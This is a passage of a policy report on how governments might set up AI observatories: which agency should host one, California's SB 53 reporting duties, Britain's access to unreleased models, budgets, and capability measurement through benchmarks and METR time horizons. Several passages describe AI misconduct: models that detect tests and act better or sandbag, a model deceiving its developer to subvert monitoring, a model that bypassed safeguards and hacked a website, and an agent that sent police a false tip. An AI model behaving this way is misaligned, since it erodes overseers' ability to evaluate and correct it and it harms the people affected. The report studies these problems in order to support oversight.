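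Older monitoring bodies have also faced governments that hide evidence. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* recounts how China obstructed WHO's investigators in early 2003, and North Korea has never let international inspectors into its test site. In both cases, physical evidence still reached other countries. Patients carried SARS to Hong Kong and Hanoi, and the shock of a nuclear explosion travels through the earth. An unreleased model in a company's data centre, by contrast, may produce no signal that an outsider could recognise. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its hardware, the computation used and the training method, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that there can be good grounds for such secrecy, but objects that it lets private firms decide what governments know.

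Bollinger and colleagues advocate public-source monitoring, but they judge that many of the traces that would best reveal an AI system outside human control are proprietary, including the internal logs of requests to a model. Outsiders can see even less when people run models on their own machines instead of in the cloud. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can reveal anomalies and build a case for access to closed ones, but can't by themselves detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. WHO has a treaty under which it can put questions to a government, whereas an observatory with no powers can only ask a company, which can refuse.

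Finally, an AI system, unlike a volcano, may behave differently when it is being observed. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the output of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests sometimes included statements that it thought it was being tested. A system that can recognise a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could, which would make a reassuring result weaker evidence than it appears.

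None of the five precedents had to monitor something that behaved differently when tested, but car regulators did. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it, and the cars passed laboratory tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. AI observatories could similarly compare what systems do in tests with what people report of them in use. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing the account a system gives its operators with the record of its actions. Volkswagen's engineers could eventually explain the cheating because they had written it into the software, but if a model has learned to cheat during training, there may be nobody who can explain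 it.

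## Choosing the host agency, the mandate and the powers

Anyone can already follow much of AI's progress for free. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, publishes estimates of the computing power behind AI models and keeps a database of benchmark scores. METR, another non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A finance ministry asked to fund an AI observatory will reasonably want to know what the observatory would provide that these organisations don't already provide for free.

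### Whether government should do this at all

Whittlestone and Clark give three reasons for building the capacity inside government. Officials who set the objectives get answers to their own questions and work close enough to the analysts to ask follow-ups. The work also produces public servants who understand the technology, and other departments can consult them on unforeseen problems. Finally, the government can use its data and tools for new purposes without asking an outside supplier. Under their proposal, the government would keep the datasets, indexes and search tools, while universities and companies would do some of the technical work under contract.

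The first reason is the strongest. A water regulator has strong reason to find out whether a new model can attack the control software its country's water companies use, while Epoch AI has little. The third reason is weaker for an observatory than for other kinds of monitoring, because anyone can collect public sources again later. But posts and web pages do disappear, so an archive of them becomes more valuable with age.

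Duplication is still a fair objection. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who admire Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), note that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and advise it to work only where it adds something unique. An observatory should likewise reuse published data and spend its time checking claims and answering local questions. If no department can name a decision the observatory would inform, the government would do better to give a grant to an existing non-profit and have one official read the results.

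A more serious objection is that politicians will interfere, and the evidence for it comes from the United States. The Commerce Department's AI safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed its new director in April 2026, four days into his tenure, partly out of dislike for Anthropic, where he had worked. In May the department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with three companies. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office,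 according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

There is an argument for moving the centre closer to decision-makers. It appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government blocked foreign access to them in June, but Transformer judges that its results had little influence on the decision. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff. But the administration could have listened to the centre and also let it publish.

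Transformer proposes writing the centre's role into law, so that a hostile administration can't easily remove it. That would help the centre survive, but it wouldn't stop a ministry from withholding a report unless the law also gave the centre a right to publish. Working from public sources offers some protection, because an outsider who suspects that a minister has suppressed a finding can repeat the analysis, which isn't possible with a test on an unreleased model. The American episode is also a reason to keep supporting non-profits, since they went on publishing after the government's own centre had stopped.

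Whittlestone and Clark say little about surveillance. In two footnotes, they say that governments should test products on existing datasets instead of gathering new data that might infringe privacy, and should take care with health data. Neither footnote covers reading people's posts, which an observatory that looks for incidents will have to collect. The people who write these posts, such as a woman complaining that a chatbot told her to stop taking her medication, haven't agreed to appear in a government file.

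The best reply is a narrow mandate. For example, a law could allow the observatory to search for the names of AI products and descriptions of malfunctions, but not for named people. It could require analysts to delete usernames once they had checked a report, and forbid them to pass posts to the police or immigration authorities unless somebody's life was in danger. The drawback is that an analyst who has deleted a username can't later ask the person who wrote the post for the logs.

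Opponents of regulation also have reason to see an observatory as a step towards it. Whittlestone and Clark write that monitoring would help governments regulate faster, and that it could be used to check products against existing rules. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security when he announced the American institute's new name in June 2025. Yet the institute relied on voluntary agreements. A body that begins by observing could still acquire regulatory work, since a later draft bill would have had the renamed centre license private auditors of AI models.

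But measurements can also weaken the case for a rule. If an observatory found that models anyone can download gave no more help with making a pathogen than a textbook does, legislators would have less reason to restrict them. Whittlestone and Clark expect good information to let governments intervene earlier and more lightly than they would through regulation. This will not reassure someone who thinks governments should never regulate AI, but that disagreement is about regulation, and keeping officials uninformed is a poor way to settle it.

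### Five possible hosts

The risks of interference and surveillance depend heavily on which agency runs the observatory. The table gives a judgement of how five kinds of host would probably perform. No government is publicly known to run an AI observatory in any of them yet.

| Host | Expertise | Independence | Freedom to publish | Connection to emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety agency | Strong on emergencies, weak on AI | Moderate, since it answers to the executive | Good for warnings, poor for confidential reports | Direct |
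| AI safety institute | Strongest on AI | Exposed to ministers and to developers' goodwill | Mixed | Through partner agencies |
| Statistics office | Strong on measurement, weak on AI | Often has legal protection | Strong, on a fixed calendar | Weak |
| Intelligence service | Strong on collection and hostile states | Low | Weak | Good within government, poor with the public |
| Independent or international body | Depends on whom it can recruit | High towards any one government, lower towards funders | Strong, though member states may bargain over wording | Weak |

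An AI safety institute has staff who can tell a real advance from an inflated claim, and Britain's AISI has shown that such an institute can also reach the people who respond to emergencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, AISI found that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted on the design of its test networks, used the result to advise organisations, for example, to fix flaws within hours instead of days. It also cautioned them against overinterpreting a test on models whose cyber safeguards AISI had disabled.

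AISI is less free to publish than its reputation suggests. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks, saying there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. The public could read the letter the next day because Burnham had asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but a prime minister who disliked the conclusion could have kept the letter private.

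Intelligence services already employ open-source analysts and can compare public reports with secret ones, but their habits of secrecy count against them as hosts. In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to recommend policy and will review how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence service would also struggle to persuade citizens that it was reading their posts only to monitor AI. Governments can recruit people with intelligence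 experience without making an intelligence service the host. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Statistics offices know how to keep a definition constant for decades and publish unwelcome figures on a date fixed in advance. They would be badly placed to judge an unverified report of a runaway AI agent at short notice. Their independence also has limits. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. A statistics office might contribute most by checking an observatory's methods while another agency handled urgent reports.

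An independent body could be a charity with a government contract, or something closer to the state, such as MITRE in the United States or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which Whittlestone and Clark both mention as having deep links to government. Ministers would find it hard to silence such a body but easy to defund it, as was clear when MITRE's contract for the vulnerability catalogue nearly expired. An international body could spread the cost among countries too small to pay for their own observatories, and might earn trust in places that would discount an American or British one. It would still depend on national agencies to act on its findings.

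A public safety agency's strengths are almost the opposite of an AI safety institute's. Its duty officers answer the phone at night and know whom to call at hospitals and power companies, but it probably employs nobody who can evaluate a model.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It requires AI developers to send certain reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

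A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

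Four kinds of event are "critical safety incidents":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count.

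| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
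| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report on the incidents reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form | The Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | The Legislature and the Governor |

The rule on internal use covers what companies do with models they haven't released, which public sources seldom reveal. The state exempts the incident reports and the summaries from its public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. The office may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The California Legislature justified the secrecy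 by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason to withhold some details, and confidentiality may also make developers more candid.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal, already running under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. As of late 2026, the office did not appear to have published a count of reports.

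This arrangement falls short of an observatory because the office waits for reports and has no duty to search for incidents or track capabilities. The definitions also exclude events that an observatory would want to record. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Unless the intrusion injured someone or did catastrophic damage, the developer would have had to report it only if the model had used deception and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute both points at length. The definitions would almost certainly exclude a case mentioned by the Associated Press, in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

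The annual report will do little to fill the gap. The statute directs the office to send it to the Legislature and the Governor but doesn't expressly require the office to publish it, although reports to a legislature normally become public. Even if the report is public, an incident in January 2027 might not appear in it until the following year, and the report would not name the company or the model. Enforcement is also uneven, because the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report would break the law without facing that fine.

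A different agency, California's Department of Technology, has the task closest to an observatory's. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A state that wanted an observatory could build on this by placing a few analysts of public sources beside the emergency office's duty desk and having them also supply evidence for the department's annual review. Those analysts should probably not read the confidential reports. If they did, a developer could claim that any public warning revealed its secrets, and the analysts might withhold information they had found in public sources.

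### Britain's lost access

Britain's AISI has some of the best access to unreleased models of any government body, but it has no legal power to make companies provide that access. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

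The arrangement failed on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the Financial Times, describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

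Politico then reported, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official defended the request on the grounds that the companies were American, and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is therefore well documented, but the evidence for the wider restriction comes mainly from press reports.

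The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it showed that a foreign government could cut off Britain's main source of information with a request to two companies. Public sources can't replace that access. AISI could not have bought Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic sold it only to selected American organisations. An observatory could have read everything the developer and its partners published about the model, collected reports of how it behaved in use, and tested the closest models that anyone could obtain. AISI has compared freely downloadable models with closed ones on cyber tasks, and no company can withdraw a model that AISI has already downloaded.

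California's law helps foreign readers. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An analyst in London can therefore read these documents without permission and has somewhat more reason to trust them than a press release.

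### Staff and budgets

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million of government backing. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, so the £360 million must cover several years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the British government had promised another £120 million. The Budget also included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Britain is therefore giving testing and incident response to different bodies, and an observatory there would need working links with both.

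The American centre received $10 million in each of the three financial years to 2026. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It also says AISI has more than three times the centre's staff, which suggests the centre employs about 30 people. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

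These figures are more an upper limit than an estimate of what an observatory would need. AISI pays specialists to break safeguards and build simulated networks, and an observatory can leave much of that work to others. Canada's disease-monitoring network, with the equivalent of twelve full-time staff and a budget of C$2.7 million, is a closer comparison, though it didn't have to compete with AI companies for staff. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some of its recruits turned down packages worth millions. Fifteen people at that top rate would cost about £2.2 million a year in salaries. With pensions, data subscriptions and testing of released models, a small observatory might need £5 million a year. That is a guess, since no such body has published accounts to check it against.

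### What the law should settle

A founding law, or a ministerial order where a law isn't possible, should name the officials who will use the findings and the decisions they expect to base on them. The director should have a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's approval. These protections are easy to draft, but the American centre's history suggests that a government will be most tempted to refuse them when they matter most. Staff should also have no financial interest in the companies they watch. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, and has called this an expensive choice.

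The observatory should be able to send developers written questions, publish those questions, and report when a developer doesn't answer. It doesn't need the power to compel answers to do this. Requiring developers to answer would produce more information, but it would also bring confidential replies, lawyers and the suspicion of regulation that Lutnick expressed, so a new observatory is better off starting without that requirement. The observatory should accept privileged access from a developer only if the developer has no control over the observatory's public findings.

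If a country already has a capable AI safety institute, the institute is probably the best host, provided that the law protects its right to publish and the emergency services have a named contact there. A state or small country without one should consider its public safety agency first and hire a university team for the technical work. In either case, an intelligence service can read the published findings and add what it knows in its own reports.

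## Measuring AI capabilities from public evidence

An observatory that has a host and a budget still has to decide what to measure. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how fast hospitals must install security updates, because released AI models can help attackers exploit known flaws. The observatory could work towards an answer in seven steps:

1. Name the risk and the decision that depends on it. Whittlestone and Clark suggest polling departments about their needs before looking for measuring tools.
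2. Choose tasks that a model would have to perform for the risk to materialise.
3. Fix the definition, including which models to test, what software to run them in and what counts as success.
4. Collect the scores that developers and independent testers have already published.
5. Test released models with the access an ordinary customer has.
6. Estimate a trend from the scores of successive models.
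7. State the uncertainty in terms the ministry can use, such as a range of dates.

### From a risk to an indicator

A government that compares AI models on only one benchmark can miss large differences in dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, an exam in academic subjects, close to the 89.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

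ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to the hospital question. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Real attackers also study patches to learn how to attack people who haven't installed them. Sixteen "flags" record how far the model gets, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

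An indicator needs a written specification so that a new analyst can produce the same number. The specification below is an illustration, and no government is known to use it.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Risk | An unskilled attacker uses a released model to exploit a flaw that hospitals haven't patched |
| Decision | The ministry's deadline for installing urgent updates |
| Quantity | Average share of ExploitBench flags that a model captures |
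| Models | The five most capable models on sale and the five most capable open-weight models |
| Access | A paid account, with safeguards on, for models on sale; the observatory's own servers for open-weight models |
| Set-up | One named version of the testing software, 300 messages per task, five runs |
| Review | An analyst reads every run that ends in a complete attack, and one in ten of the others |
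| Publication | Average score with a 95% interval, and the number of complete attacks, within 14 days of a model's release |
| Retirement | A harder test enters service when the best model reaches 80% |
| Known gaps | One program, no defenders, no hospital equipment |

The set-up needs this much detail because small differences in it change the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. The difference is too small to affect a hospital's patching schedule, but an observatory that compared one model's score from the first report with another model's score from the second would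 partly be measuring differences in procedure.

### How the American government tested released models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best public example of a government carrying out most of these steps. The first, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In safeguard tests using a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

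When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it committed to nine benchmarks beforehand so that it couldn't pick them according to the results. It downloaded the model, ran it on rented servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model properly. It tested every model with the same software and the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Two of the benchmarks were not public, including PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language.

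| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Repairing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |

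DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI instead found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table suggests a reason for the difference, since V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark but 16 points behind on the private one.

An observatory could copy almost all of this, except that CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2 used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. The customer versions may refuse to write an attack, and the observatory would then record a lower score. That score correctly describes what a customer can obtain today, but it is little evidence of what somebody could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The gap mostly disappears for open-weight models, because anyone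 who runs one can strip out its safeguards. The observatory should therefore publish separate series for open-weight and closed models, and describe its scores for closed models as minimums.

By July 2026 the most capable Chinese models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its release, before anyone could download it. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because the testers based it on a single benchmark. Publishing early results with an honest margin of error is good practice for an observatory, which will often have only days for tests that should take weeks.

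In June, the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from releasing assessments of models, but CAISI published both of these afterwards. The restriction may have been brief, or it may have covered only American models, since both assessments concern Chinese ones. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first results as proof that "American AI dominates". Readers outside the United States might reasonably discount a finding introduced that way, but they can repeat much of the work themselves, because anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run the public benchmarks.

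### Turning many benchmarks into one score

A minister can't follow nine benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with both problems by borrowing a method from school examinations, called item response theory. If pupils sit different papers but some papers have pupils in common, an examiner can work out how hard each paper was and how able each pupil is. Epoch treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the papers, and assumes that

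expected score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ, the logistic function, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. Because benchmarks overlap, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both.

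The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than one that scores 150. Older models' scores can change slightly when Epoch adds data, so an observatory that quotes the index should save the dated version it used.

CAISI uses a simpler version, which leaves out *a* and works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. To estimate a lag in months, CAISI finds the date when leading American models reached the Chinese model's level.

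Combining scores also requires deciding how much each capability matters. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. That is reasonable for a general comparison but odd for a ministry worried about cyberattacks on hospitals, since cyber gets only a fifth of the weight. In July CAISI fitted a separate cyber scale. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but on the cyber scale it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

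A model's rank on Epoch's index can depend on which benchmarks are included. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. An observatory can use the general index to decide which new models to test promptly, but it needs a narrower measure to judge a particular danger.

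### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is meant to describe what a model can do in terms that an official would recognise, which neither index does. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR pays contractors with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the time that quality testers took. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* identifies this as logistic regression,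 and the fitted curve can be written as

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even.

In an invented example where *h* is two hours and *b* is 0.75, the model has a 37% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, is about 19 minutes. The same model could appear in headlines as able to do two hours' work or 19 minutes' work, so an observatory should always give the success rate along with the horizon.

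The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

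The people in METR's tests lacked background knowledge of the tasks, like new employees or freelancers. METR accepts that they therefore probably took longer than someone who knows the project would. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, calling the human sample exceedingly small and biased, and the tasks contrived. A computer scores every task, and none involves working with another person or program. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

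That is a good argument against using the time horizon to forecast unemployment, but it is weaker for hacking, because an attack on a server either works or doesn't, and an attacker starts without the knowledge that the server's owners have. The lack of defenders in the tests is a bigger problem, because real organisations have people and software looking for intruders.

Time-horizon trends that include 2023 and 2024 may overstate how quickly models were improving. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are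 tenfold increases. Leading models passed through most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes.

### Extrapolating the trend

METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. It also gave three doubling times for the horizon of leading models, depending on where the trend starts. The number of doublings projected over twelve months is 365 divided by the doubling time in days. A doubling time of 89 days gives 4.1 doublings, which would multiply the 320-minute horizon by about 17.

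| Start of trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest figure is about half a week of work and the highest is more than two weeks. All three figures come from the same organisation, tasks and starting model, and differ only in how much historical data the trend uses. An observatory that published only the middle figure would hide the choice that most affects the result.

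Even this range is too narrow, because it treats 320 minutes as exact. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% reduction applied to Opus 4.5, the range would run from about 16 to 73 hours.

The next measurements were above all three trends. The projections had reached 7 to 9 hours by early February 2026, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the measurement was compatible with any of the three. The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR needs tasks that a model fails to complete in order to find that model's limit.

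METR then estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March. Even the fastest trend gives only about 14 hours for the end of that month. This is some evidence for the fast trend, although Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. METR also warned that its tasks couldn't support reliable measurements above 16 hours, so they couldn't reliably measure any value in the range projected for November, 19 to 92 hours.

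METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Observatories should restart their projections from the new tasks instead of adding new results to the old 320-minute figure, because changing the tasks can change the measured horizon even if the model stays the same.

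Figures from real work are much lower than the projections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. So the task length at which they succeeded half the time was probably under four hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

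The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, which warns that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and need less background knowledge. OpenAI's agents were also improving quickly. In March they had succeeded at only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam is right that nobody should read 92 hours as two weeks of an employee's work. But slow progress on messy office tasks shouldn't reassure a hospital, because its attackers need only a program that works. An observatory advising a hospital should plan for the upper part of the range.

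The published statement could be a short forecast that officials can use for planning and auditors can check a year later: "If past trends continue, by next November leading models will succeed half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person between 19 and 92 hours. They will probably succeed much less often at ordinary work."

### How measures fail, and what to do about it

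A benchmark stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, which is known as saturation. Epoch AI designed Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to resist saturation. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

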